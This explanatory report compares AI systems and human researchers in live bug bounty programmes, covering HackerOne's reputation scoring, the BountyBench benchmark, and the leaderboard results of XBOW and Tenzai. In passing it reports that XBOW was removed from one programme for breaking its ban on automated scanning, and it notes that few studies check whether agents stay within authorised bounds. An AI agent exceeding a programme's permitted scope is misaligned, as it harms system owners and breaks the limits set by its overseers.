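# Comparing AI systems and human researchers in live vulnerability programmes

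## How live vulnerability programmes work and how they differ from benchmarks

A live vulnerability programme is a standing invitation to find and report security flaws in systems in real use. An organisation publishes its rules, outsiders probe its websites or software within those rules, and the organisation fixes the flaws they find. A programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty, while one that usually pays nothing is called a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP). Many organisations run their programmes through a platform such as HackerOne, which receives the reports and keeps a reputation score for each participant.

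For years, the participants in live vulnerability programmes were people using tools they had written or bought. AI systems built on large language models now submit reports too, and can appear on the same leaderboards as people. Organisations run these programmes to get their flaws fixed and set the rules on payment and credit for that purpose, so the programmes weren't designed to compare how well people and AI systems find flaws. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method, are designed for measurement, but they leave out much of what makes the live work hard.

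### One flaw from discovery to repair

In an invented example, a ticket shop lets each customer download an invoice from a web address that ends in the order number. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the order belongs to them, so anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's name, address and purchases.

A researcher suspects that an online ticket shop lets one customer fetch another's invoice. Before testing anything, she reads the programme's scope, which lists the systems and test methods it permits. The shop allows tests on its main site but forbids floods of traffic and any contact with real customers' data. She therefore opens two accounts of her own, buys the cheapest ticket on each, and successfully fetches the second account's invoice while logged in to the first. Her search is an uncurated task because no test designer selected the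 shop, prepared it or supplied a known answer, and she could just as easily have found nothing.

The researcher then has to convince the owner that the flaw is real. Salesforce, for example, asks for a clear title, the affected product, steps to reproduce the flaw, its business impact and supporting material such as screenshots. The platform credits the report to an entrant, which may be a person, a team, a company or an AI system with its operators.

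The programme then triages the report, checking whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the stages a report can pass through, starting with New. If the owner pays for HackerOne's triage service, the platform's analysts validate the report before passing it to the owner for review. Once the report is marked Triaged, everyone should treat the flaw as live and reproducible. After the flaw is repaired and retested, the report is closed as Resolved, which adds seven points to the researcher's reputation. A report marked Informative is correct but calls for no action, often because the owner accepts the risk, and it doesn't change the researcher's reputation. Not Applicable takes away five points and Spam takes away ten. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* describes a similar process, in which the platform's triage team reproduces the flaw and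 checks the scope before the owner sees the report.

If somebody else reported the invoice flaw the day before, the researcher's report is a duplicate, and she usually gets no money for it. HackerOne also treats a report as a duplicate when the owner already knew of the problem, or when one repair resolves several reports. HackenProof, another platform, includes flaws that someone found elsewhere, provided the company can show evidence. In each case the researcher still found a real flaw by her own work, so a measure of skill should count all valid findings, not only paid reports. A valid finding is a distinct, real, in-scope flaw that triage has confirmed, whether or not its finder was first.

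If the researcher was the first to report the flaw, the owner pays her and fixes it. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page last revised in January 2025, describes how the software company handles reports. Staff usually trust the validation by HackerOne's analysts. They rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that turns features of a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account, into a number from 0 to 10. One colleague must approve the award for a low or medium score, and two must approve it for a high or critical one. For medium scores and above, GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage and the rest when the fix ships, or after 30 days if the fix takes longer. The details become public 30 days after the patch. At the ticket shop, the developers add the missing ownership check and the researcher confirms that her attack no longer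 works. After that, nobody can test another entrant on the same flaw.

Say she sends the shop twenty reports in a year and twelve of them turn out to be valid findings. Two fractions describe her record:

- Precision = valid findings ÷ judged reports = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%
- Recall = flaws found ÷ all flaws present in the target = 12 ÷ ?

Triage provides both numbers needed to calculate the share of a researcher's reports that are valid. The share of existing flaws she found can't be calculated, because the shop running the programme doesn't know how many flaws it had. If she found 12 flaws in a year, that would be a quarter of the total if there were 48 and 3% if there were 400.

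### Bounties, contests and capture-the-flag events

People also search for flaws in several kinds of contest, which news reports tend to treat as the same. The contests differ in who picks the target, whether anyone knows the answer beforehand, who gets the credit and who judges. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though individual organisers depart from it.

| Type | Who picks the target | Is the answer known? | Who gets credit | Who judges |
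|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The owner sets the scope, the entrant chooses within it | No | The first to report | The owner, often with the platform's analysts |
| Disclosure programme | As in a bug bounty | No | The first to report, usually without money | The owner, sometimes with a platform's analysts |
| Timed exploit contest | The organiser lists products, the entrant picks from the list | Only to the entrant, who arrives with an attack ready | Whoever demonstrates the attack, often with less for a repeat | The organiser's judges, on the spot |
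| Code-audit contest | The owner, who freezes one version of the code | No | Everyone who reports the flaw before the deadline, often sharing one prize | Judges whom the organiser appoints |
| Capture-the-flag event | The organiser, who builds it | Yes | Every team that solves the task | A program that checks a secret string |

In timed exploit contests, of which Pwn2Own is the best known, only the demonstration is timed. Entrants search for flaws beforehand, over weeks that nobody records, so a win is weak evidence of how quickly or cheaply they find them. Code-audit contests are closer to an experiment because all entrants read the same code during the same days, although the number of flaws in it remains unknown.

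In capture-the-flag events (CTFs), by contrast, the organiser hides a string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate flaw, and whoever submits the string has solved the task. This makes CTFs convenient for testing AI. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of research on security agents, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that such tasks have well-defined success conditions and are easy to reuse, but warn that they may reward a kind of puzzle-solving that differs from breaking into production systems.

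The credit column matters most when comparing people and machines. In a bug bounty, only the first to report a flaw gets the reward, and in an audit contest, each extra finder may shrink the others' share. A trial of skill can avoid both problems by keeping submissions sealed and not reducing anyone's credit when several entrants find the same flaw.

### Turning old bounties into fixed tasks

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built *BountyBench*, a benchmark, from finished bug bounties. They picked 25 open-source systems and 40 flaws for which reporters had earned between $10 and $30,485. They rebuilt each system with the flaw still in it, including the code and, where needed, a running server and a filled database. For every flaw, they wrote an exploit (a script that carries out the attack) and either checked the existing patch or wrote one. Adding a task could take tens of hours.

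One of the 40 closely resembles the ticket shop's flaw. Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete other customers' projects because the line of code that deleted projects never checked who owned them.

Each flaw is the basis for three tasks for an AI agent, which is a language model running inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In the Exploit task, the agent receives the details of the flaw and must carry out the attack. In the Patch task, it must repair the code. The Detect task is closest to a bounty hunter's work. The agent gets the code, access to any running server and the logins it needs, but no hint about where to look, and must submit a working exploit.

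A program judges whether the agent passes Detect. The agent can pass by breaking a condition that should always hold, for instance by crashing the server. Otherwise the program runs the exploit on the flawed version, s₀, and then on copies s₁ to sₖ, each with one known flaw repaired. The agent passes if the exploit works on s₀ and fails on at least one sᵢ. The reasoning is that an attack that stops working when a particular flaw is repaired must have depended on that flaw. For Lunary, the exploit deletes the project on the original but not on the copy with the ownership check.

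Unlike the ticket shop's programme, the benchmark gives every agent the same systems in the same state. At the shop, a second researcher may start after a vulnerability has been fixed. The benchmark also lists 40 vulnerabilities, so it is possible to calculate the share each agent found. Each agent had up to three attempts, and anyone can reset a system and repeat the test without needing an analyst to decide whether a report is convincing.

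Testing systems on the same tasks also reveals causes of performance differences that a live result would hide. OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's own coding tool Codex CLI, solved five of the 40 Detect tasks (12.5%), the best score. The same model solved none in the plainer scaffold that Zhang and colleagues wrote. On Patch, it scored 90% in Codex CLI and 35% in the plainer scaffold. Five successes against none is thin evidence, but the Patch gap is hard to attribute to chance. That gap comes from the scaffold and the limits that went with it, so a leaderboard that listed both entries as "o3" would be misleading.

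Hints also made a large difference. In one version of the study, the eight agents solved Detect tasks worth a combined $9,700 without hints. When they knew the category of weakness, such as a missing authorisation check, the total rose to $18,705. Much of the difficulty apparently lay in knowing where to look. Zhang and colleagues later extended the test to ten agents, and the top scores did not change.

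All of these scores belong to models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models do well on similar fixed tasks. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of finding and patching security bugs, a model listed as Wonder led with 80.36% on 5 November 2026, and GPT-6 Sol followed with 77.98%. Because the tasks differ, the gap between 12.5% and 80.36% does not measure progress.

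BountyBench's main weakness as a stand-in for live work is that it scores agents against a list of 40 known flaws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is limited to flaws they have added. An agent that discovered a new, real flaw would normally get no credit unless its attack happened to trigger one of the general checks, whereas in a live programme new flaws are the ones that earn money. The list also consists of flaws that earlier bounty hunters found, so the score measures overlap with their past successes, and an agent that tends to find different flaws would look worse than it is. Memorisation of the published reports is a more familiar worry but less of a concern here, because $7,920 of the $9,700 came from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

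### What the live setting adds

Live programmes differ from benchmarks in their defences as well as their unlisted flaws. A real ticket shop has a firewall that blocks odd requests, a login page that locks after too many attempts, and perhaps someone in operations who notices the testing. Other customers keep changing the data, so a strange response may come from a flaw or just from their activity. BountyBench's agents could read the source code, while an outsider testing the shop usually sees only the web pages and has to guess the rest.

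Target difficulty, or how hard it is to find another flaw in a given target at a given time, rises as hunters find the easy flaws and falls when the developers release something new. Owners can also raise it deliberately. For example, when GitLab receives a report about permissions, its staff look for the same mistake in other parts of the product, which leaves fewer flaws for the next entrant to find.

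Scope rules can also limit what an entrant reports. Downloading a thousand invoices would be the quickest way to learn how far the invoice flaw reaches, but the rules prohibit it, so an entrant that ignored them might well report more than an entrant that followed them. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on agents and found that only 5 measured whether an agent stayed within its authorised bounds.

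In a live programme, the system's owner also judges each report against what the system is meant to do. GitLab has received reports about HTML in Markdown text, and closes them when the HTML does nothing that Markdown doesn't already allow. Software could not reach that verdict without knowing what GitLab intended. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*, a November 2026 interview in Help Net Security, Kara Sprague says that code may not reveal why a refund needs approval, and that a tester who doesn't know the reason cannot recognise the abuse. She thinks people keep an advantage in such cases. Her view calls for some caution because HackerOne sells access to human researchers, and she herself calls the evidence suggestive.

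Programme owners also have a growing number of reports to judge. Sprague reports that submissions to bug bounty platforms have grown 2.8-fold since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9-fold, so the valid share has fallen by about a third (1.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.68). Most of the other reports are classed as duplicates, informative, out of scope or spam. Part of the fall may reflect a backlog, since a growing number of reports await further information or a decision. It is unclear whether AI explains the rest, because Sprague says she cannot reliably separate reports by people from reports by models, and many good reports involve both. Programmes have responded with private tiers and with submission limits that depend on an entrant's track record, so two entrants of equal skill may no longer have equal access.

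### How rarely anyone makes the comparison

Few researchers compare agents with people, perhaps because there is so much to control. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published from January 2023 to March 2026. In their table of comparisons, 36 papers compare an agent with conventional tools, 28 with other agents and 12 with humans.

Even 12% is a generous count, because the twelve include BountyBench, whose main text describes no runs by people. Its human element is the bounty that somebody once earned for each flaw. The other cases that Nie and colleagues single out come from controlled settings, such as a study of agents and professional testers trying to gain higher privileges on a computer, and comparisons with teams in capture-the-flag events. However, the review leaves out work that exists only as a preprint, which may be a large share of the research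 in such a fast-moving field. Nie and colleagues call human baselines valuable but hard to standardise, because expertise varies and people rely on tacit strategies that task descriptions don't record.

The live cases that draw the most attention are the rise of the company XBOW's AI system on HackerOne's leaderboard and a Stanford test on a working university network. Raw results in cases like these are hard to interpret. If an AI system and a researcher both enter the ticket shop's programme for a month, the system might finish with thirty valid findings and the researcher with ten. But the system may have run day and night on a hundred machines while she worked evenings. It may have been invited to a part of the site that she never saw, or started a week earlier, when the easy flaws were still there. Its operators may have thrown away two hundred bad reports before they sent the good ones.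 A fair comparison therefore depends on deciding which conditions must be equal before a difference in results can be called a difference in ability.

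## What a place at the top of a bug bounty leaderboard shows

HackerOne ranks participants by reputation, a score that rises when programmes accept their reports and falls when programmes reject them. In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW reached first place in the US ranking, and its makers later said this had proved AI could match human security research. The security company Tenzai came first for the third quarter of 2026 with an AI model that anyone can download. Either result is a measure of skill only to the extent that skill is what earns points.

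### How HackerOne awards points

A new account starts with 100 points, and its score can't fall below zero. HackerOne's *Reputation*, the help page that sets out the rules, lists the points for each outcome of triage:

| Outcome of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or Resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent before that report became public | +2 |
| Duplicate sent after the owner had already resolved the original | 0 |
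| Informative | 0 |
| Not Applicable, or a duplicate of a Not Applicable report | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent after that report became public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

If a triaged report later closes as anything other than Resolved, the researcher loses the seven points. Researchers who withdraw a Not Applicable report lose no points.

A bounty brings further points. Their number depends on how the payment compares with the programme's mean bounty and with the standard deviation, which measures how widely its payments spread:

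- +50 for a bounty at least one standard deviation above the mean
- +25 for any other bounty above the mean
- +15 for a bounty at or below the mean, but no more than one standard deviation below it
- +10 for anything smaller

An entrant can collect top-tier points from programmes that pay little. If a programme pays $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $600, a $1,600 bounty earns 50 points. The same bounty earns only 10 at a programme with a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000. HackerOne counts a programme's first ten bounties as the lowest tier, then recalculates the points once there are enough payments to compare.

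Collaborators split the points for a bounty according to their shares of the money, but each gets the full seven points for a valid report. Three people who find one flaw together therefore earn 21 of these points in total, while a lone researcher would earn seven.

It is less clear how reports to disclosure programmes count. HackerOne applies its table to bounty programmes and Challenges, and gives no reputation for reports to one class of disclosure programme, the Essential VDP. The page lists no separate values for other disclosure programmes. Because these usually pay nothing, a report to one of them could normally earn at most seven points. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the leaderboards already separate bounty programmes from disclosure programmes, so an entrant might lead one board and not appear on the other.

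Bug bounty programmes have many leaderboards, so a claim to first place is complete only with the quarter, the date and the filter used. FireCompass (2026), a security company that entered its own AI agent, reports that the leaderboards reset each quarter and are recalculated daily. It quotes its own positions under a filter for American businesses testing web applications.

### Many small findings against a few large ones

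Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, spend a quarter on well-established bounty programmes. Ana sends 40 valid reports, each earning a bounty in the lowest tier. Ben sends 10, each earning one in the top tier.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Points for valid reports | 40 × 7 = 280 | 10 × 7 = 70 |
| Points for bounties | 40 × 10 = 400 | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Total | 680 | 570 |
| Average points per valid report | 17 | 57 |

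Ana finishes 110 points ahead, although each of Ben's findings is worth more than three of hers. She would have passed him with her 34th report. Ranking by total points favours any entrant that can search many sites at once, as an AI system can if its operators pay for the computing.

The rules also penalise mistakes only lightly. If a quarter of an entrant's reports earn low-tier bounties and the rest close as Not Applicable, every four reports still gain 17 − (3 × 5) = 2 points. If the rest close as Informative, the gain is the full 17. FireCompass claimed several top-three places in 2026, although according to its *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), programmes had accepted only 19 of the 150 reports it sent from April to June. HackerOne does restrict how many reports an entrant may send once its reputation drops, which limits guessing somewhat.

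Two averages on each participant's profile distinguish Ana from Ben better than the total does. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, counting only the points for triage outcomes. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50. HackerOne calculates Signal only after more than three closed reports, and Impact only after more than three bounties. Ana and Ben both have the maximum Signal of 7, because all their reports were valid, but her Impact is 10 and his is 50. In HackerOne's own example, Alice and Bob have 141 points each, but Alice has a Signal of 4.6 and an Impact of 15.83, while Bob has 2.09 and 9.5, so her reports are more reliable and more serious than his.

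HackerOne's Signal score is a poor measure of precision because it excludes duplicates and Informative reports. An entrant could submit a hundred reports of harmless behaviour, have them all closed as Informative, and keep a perfect score.

Bounties may come to reflect severity more closely than points do. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Help Net Security that routine medium-severity flaws will probably earn less as AI makes them easier to find. Under the current rules, a report that earned even the smallest bounty would still be worth 17 points.

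### How XBOW reached first place

XBOW is both the system and the company that Oege de Moor founded after leading GitHub Next, GitHub's research group. Its engineers first tested the system on capture-the-flag tasks and then on open-source software, where it could read the code. *The Road to Top 1*, a June 2025 post by XBOW's head of security, Nico Waisman, describes the move to HackerOne as a test on live systems without access to their code. XBOW had no inside knowledge of the targets but had a good deal of help choosing them.

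HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, more than a start-up could afford to search. XBOW used language models and some manual work to turn each programme's scope into a list of permitted web addresses, then added related subdomains. It made mistakes, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed it. A scoring system then ranked the sites by features such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, the underlying technology and the presence of a firewall. The score was meant to make the best use of computing time. Large companies often run several near-identical copies of a site, so the engineers compared page contents and screenshots to group the copies and avoid searching the same site twice. Human bounty hunters also pick promising targets, but rarely from a ranked list of this size, and the choice of target can determine how many flaws there are to find.

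XBOW then searched the chosen sites and passed each suspected flaw to a validator, an automatic check that tries to confirm it. For cross-site scripting (XSS), for example, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in a browser and checked whether the planted code had run. Some validators used a language model and others were ordinary programs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, prefers ordinary programs, and NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* attributes the system's success to checks that don't rely on a model's judgement.

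XBOW's security team read every finding before submitting it, because HackerOne required human review of reports from automated tools, but Waisman's post describes the system as needing "no human input". De Moor made a narrower claim in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, saying that people supply the starting address and sometimes login details, and XBOW then works alone until it has a list of exploits. He also said that each task had a time budget, and that engineers stepped in to improve the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. He put the false alarm rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. XBOW hasn't published how many findings its reviewers rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether they approved nearly everything or rejected a large share.

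XBOW had also cost more to run than it had earned in bounties at that point, though some payments were still to come. De Moor called it "quite compute intensive and not cheap". The ranking doesn't account for these costs, so a company with investors can reach a higher place by spending money that a self-employed researcher could not earn back.

XBOW's first place in June was on HackerOne's leaderboard for the United States. On 18 August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also come first worldwide for the second quarter, and that it had reached the top shortly before that month's Black Hat security conference. He considered the company's question answered and said that the company would stop competing for leaderboard position and concentrate on testing customers' software before release.

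### What became of XBOW's reports

The June post gives a figure of nearly 1,060 submissions and a breakdown that adds up to 1,044. Programmes had judged 886 of these.

| State | Reports | Share of judged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 23% |
| Informative | 209 | 24% |
| Not Applicable | 36 | 4% |
| New | 33 | not yet judged |
| Pending review | 125 | not yet judged |

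XBOW had 433 resolved or triaged reports, which is 41% of all its reports and 49% of the 886 that were judged. If the 208 duplicates were also real flaws, the valid total would rise to 641, or 72% of those judged. That is an upper estimate, because HackerOne also labels a report a duplicate when it repeats an invalid report or when the same entrant has already reported the flaw. On these figures, XBOW's precision is therefore between 49% and 72%.

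This is a respectable record on a platform that attracts many worthless reports, but it doesn't fit the post's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue. They closed 245 as Informative or Not Applicable. XBOW explains that many of the Informative reports covered flaws that the programmes exclude, either because of their type or because they were in other companies' products. Those reports may have described real flaws, but excluded findings don't count as valid. XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of the Not Applicable reports.

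XBOW's figures also show how many reports Signal can leave out. If all 433 accepted reports counted towards it, and HackerOne deducted points for all 36 Not Applicable ones, XBOW's Signal would be (433 × 7 − 36 × 5) ÷ 469 ≈ 6.1 out of a possible 7. The other 417 judged reports would not affect the score.

The severity figures are harder to use. According to the post, programme owners rated XBOW's reports from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That makes 885 ratings, about twice the number of accepted reports. The total is almost identical to the 886 judged reports, which suggests that the ratings include duplicates and rejected reports, but the post doesn't explain this, and its breakdown by state isn't limited to 90 days. A third of the ratings were high or critical, but this doesn't show that a third of XBOW's accepted findings were that serious.

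NYU's page adds to the confusion by crediting XBOW with 285 vulnerabilities, a number that matches none of these counts.

### The argument over XBOW's result

Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. He gave XBOW's score as around 17. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but he almost certainly meant Impact, because a leading entrant's total reputation would be far higher. An average of 17 points per bounty is close to the 15 that HackerOne gives for a payment at or somewhat below a programme's mean, so XBOW's record resembles Ana's more than Ben's.

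Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, looked at the badges on XBOW's profile and saw types of flaw that basic automation can find, such as leaked data and cross-site scripting. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, thought the findings varied widely in impact but were all easy for software to confirm. This follows from the design, because a validator can confirm that planted code ran in a browser but would struggle to confirm the refund abuse that Sprague described.

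De Moor denied that XBOW's findings were shallow and promised to publish more complex examples. The company had already found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a remote-access product for company networks, that affected more than 2,000 hosts. In a June 2025 Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, an XBOW developer with the username moyix conceded that many of the findings were cross-site scripting flaws, but said this was because such flaws are so common. He added that every report included a working demonstration and that many were critical. A handful of serious discoveries is enough to show that XBOW could sometimes find serious flaws, but not to establish how often it did.

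*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Prins. It says that XBOW flagged mostly one type of flaw, that a well-paid expert checked each report, and that most of the programmes were unpaid. XBOW's own post partly supports the last point, since it attributes most of the 303 triaged reports to disclosure programmes. Fewer skilled people search unpaid programmes, so easier flaws probably remain in them. However, nobody can work out from the published figures how much these programmes helped XBOW's rank without knowing which of them count towards reputation.

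Results also differed greatly between programmes. One Hacker News commenter counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed ones for Walt Disney, and 3 out of 43 for AT&T. The developer replied that programmes often rejected real flaws because of their own policies, and another commenter noted that AT&T's rules exclude far more. These counts are small and informal, but they suggest that an entrant could raise its precision considerably by choosing different programmes.

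A commenter called hinterlands argued that most programmes pay little, so many top researchers take salaried or consulting work instead, and those who do hunt for bounties often prefer finding a few prestigious flaws to finding many routine ones. XBOW outscored everyone who was collecting HackerOne points in those months, which is a much smaller achievement than outperforming the best human researchers. Hinterlands still thought it valuable, because so many simple flaws go unfixed when nobody is looking for them.

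### Why people and companies now have separate boards

HackerOne admitted the first AI systems, which it calls hackbots, under special rules in February 2025. Complaints followed once XBOW was ahead of individual researchers, and in August the platform separated individuals from what it called AI-powered collectives. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW was a company with several people and venture funding behind it. He said its use of AI wasn't the deciding difference, because many individual hackers also used AI.

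HackerOne's announcement, *Hacking in the Age of AI*, presents the change as a way to show how each entrant achieved its results. In it, Prins says that hackbots did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individuals still found most of the high-impact flaws worldwide, but he gives no figures for this.

The split made the leaderboards fairer to individuals, who no longer have to outscore funded companies to lead one. But it sorts entrants by whether they are individuals or companies, not by whether they use AI. A researcher who uses AI agents for most of the work can apparently still rank as an individual, and a company of human testers would rank among the businesses. Comparing the leaders of the two boards would therefore mix the effects of AI with those of staff and money. XBOW's worldwide result is also ambiguous, because it came at about the time of the split and Waisman doesn't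 specify whether the board still included individuals.

### Tenzai and the AI companies of 2026

By 2026, AI companies were competing with one another for first place. HACKBOX (2026), a Singapore firm, claimed the top position in HackerOne's "monthly overall rankings" for the fourth quarter of 2025. The firm confused a month with a quarter and did not specify a leaderboard filter.

Shinobi, another AI security firm, published a screenshot showing it in first place on the business board on 10 August 2026, along with more detail about its work. Its staff set each target's limits, created some of the accounts, checked every finding by hand and edited the reports. They mostly submitted flaws of high or critical severity. Shinobi claims that programmes accepted more than 80% of its reports and marked the rest as duplicates.

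Its list of 161 findings looks very different from what critics saw in XBOW's record a year earlier. The largest group, 62 findings, were flaws like the ticket shop's, where changing an identifier reveals another customer's data. Another 17 were business-logic flaws, in which someone abuses a process such as a refund, and only 6 were cross-site scripting. The vendor classified these findings itself, after its staff had selected them. Even so, they are evidence against assuming that the weaknesses Prins described in 2025 still apply to current systems. Human researchers' work has changed too. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72% of researchers named business logic as their fastest-growing category, Sprague told Help Net Security.

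Tenzai, an Israeli start-up, was competing in the same quarter as Shinobi. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes a three-month contest to find flaws in the systems of government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. The Korean broadcaster SBS identifies this contest as HackerOne's reputation leaderboard and reports that Tenzai finished first for the third quarter, but gives neither a score nor a filter for that result. Tenzai is a company, so it presumably led the business board, which would mean it beat other companies but not necessarily the leading individual. Shinobi's first place in August is consistent with this, because the rankings change daily and Tenzai could have overtaken it by the end of September.

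SBS doesn't describe the work of Tenzai's staff either. If HackerOne still required human review of automated findings, as it did for XBOW, someone at Tenzai checked the reports before submitting them. How much else the staff did, such as choosing targets or improving the scaffold during the quarter, is unknown.

Most of the attention went to the model, which Tenzai said was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, meaning that Z.ai publishes the numbers learned in training so that others can run and adapt it. 商傳媒's *中國開源模型奪駭客競賽冠軍 資安巨頭示警大規模攻擊威脅* (2026), drawing on foreign media, reports that the team used only GLM throughout the quarter, although it mistakes Tenzai for Tenable, another security company. In the same article, Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, says that open-weight models in general are much cheaper than those of OpenAI or Anthropic and have far fewer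 safety restrictions. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it was released.

If Tenzai did use only GLM, a company can reach first place without a closed American model. That wouldn't show that GLM 5.2 finds flaws better than Claude or GPT, which other entrants used on the same platform. Tenzai's scaffold, budget, staff and choice of targets all contributed to its score, and a model with fewer restrictions may do work that a more capable one refuses. To separate these effects, someone would have to run several models in Tenzai's scaffold, on the same targets and with the same budget.

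## Defining the entrants and counting their effort

Tenzai's first place came from a mixture of people and AI, as do most human researchers' results now. A comparison needs to specify what each entrant consists of and how much work went into its result.

### Five kinds of entrant

- A person without AI uses ordinary tools, such as scanners and scripts, but no language model.
- A person using AI chooses what to work on and asks a model for ideas, explanations or code, or hands it whole tasks.
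- A team is several people who share the work and the credit. Its members may or may not use AI, so a comparison has to specify which.
- A company running an AI system pays for the computing and employs staff who choose targets, maintain the scaffold and check results.
- An agent left alone receives a target and gets no human help until it submits its reports or runs out of time.

XBOW competed in 2025 as a company running an AI system, since its staff read every finding before submitting it.

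These five kinds make ten possible pairings, each of which answers a different question, and a headline about AI against humans could refer to several of them.

| Pairing | Question |
|---|---|
| Agent left alone against a person without AI | Can software do this work as well as an unaided person? |
| Person using AI against a person without AI | How much does AI help people? |
| Agent left alone against a person using AI | Does a person still add anything? |
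| Company running an AI system against the same agent left alone | How much of the company's result comes from its staff? |
| Company running an AI system against a team | Which should a programme owner hire? |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An agent might find more flaws than unaided researchers do, but fewer than the same researchers find when they use it.

### Why a group without AI is hard to assemble

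In 2025, 70% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed used AI tools. Bugcrowd (2026) put the share at 82% among more than 2,000 participants, up from 64% in 2023. YesWeHack's *'AI a force multiplier not a replacement', small vs large models* reports 91%, from a survey in about late 2025. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models, the most capable ones. HackerOne (2026) also surveyed 408 active researchers that summer, and 85% said they were building their AI skills, which isn't quite the same as using AI.

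The platforms asked different people different questions, so these figures don't form a trend. They also don't show how many researchers use AI to find flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 80% of Ethical Hackers Now Use AI*, Bugcrowd's respondents use AI to analyse code and automate repetitive work, but also to polish their reports.

Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) has more direct evidence, because the company runs a bug bounty for WordPress software and asks researchers whether they used AI in the research for each report. The share of reports for which they had used it rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in April 2026. Researchers earn the same either way, so they have little reason to lie. But the figure is a share of reports, not of researchers, so a few prolific AI users could account for much of the rise.

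If nine in ten researchers use AI, an organiser would have to approach about 200 to find 20 who don't, even if everyone agreed to take part. Those 20 might also differ from their peers in other ways, for instance by specialising in flaws that AI rarely finds. The organiser could instead ask AI users to go without it, but they would then be tested without a tool they normally use.

Checking that they comply is harder still, because bounty hunters usually work unsupervised on their own computers. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne began verifying researchers' identities in the third quarter of 2026. However, an identity check doesn't reveal how someone found a flaw. An organiser would probably have to provide the computers, block access to AI models and record the screens.

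Old results aren't a safe human baseline either. HackerOne told Ng that there was a sudden shift in February 2026 from a "human-only submission environment", but most respondents to HackerOne's own survey were already using AI tools in 2025.

### Recording what people did at each stage

Companies often call their systems autonomous without specifying what their staff did. A record of human involvement at each stage is more useful. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, for example, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in operating systems, device firmware and web applications, and people helped at nearly every stage. For Windows drivers, the researchers suggested which parts of the code to examine. During the firmware work, an agent asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, a device that captures radio traffic, and they had to operate the hardware themselves.

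The researchers earned $10,000 from a Google bounty programme for one flaw in the Linux kernel. An agent directed the search towards the right code and worked out the cause of the crash, but then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's defences. A human expert found a way round it, and the agent completed most of the remaining attack with further hints. Describing the flaw as "found by AI" or "found by experts" would be inaccurate because both contributed to the work.

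Checking the agents' reports also took a lot of human work. The agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, with a demonstration for each. A second automated check left about half for people to examine by hand. Many of these were still false alarms, sometimes because the attack worked only in a test environment.

The table below records human involvement for an invented company, Tern, which ran its AI system on the ticket shop's programme for ten days.

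| Stage | What Tern's staff did | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the shop from a list of 12 programmes | 4 |
| Supplying credentials | Opened two customer accounts and passed the phone check | 2 |
| Steering | Restarted four stuck runs and once suggested looking at refunds | 6 |
| Checking | Tested 48 suspected flaws and discarded 22 | 22 |
| Writing the report | Edited the system's drafts of 26 reports | 6 |
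| Total | | 40 |

Triage confirmed 20 of the 26 reports as valid, so Tern's precision was 77%. If the 22 discarded reports were all wrong, the system's precision without its staff would have been 20 ÷ 48, or 42%. If the system found a refund flaw after the suggestion about refunds, Tern shouldn't count it as the agent's unaided work.

### NeuroGrid and its supervised agents

In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag event with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 AI-agent teams, leaving out teams that never attempted a challenge. The agents connected to the event through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. People supervised the agents, so NeuroGrid compared people who had agents with people who didn't.

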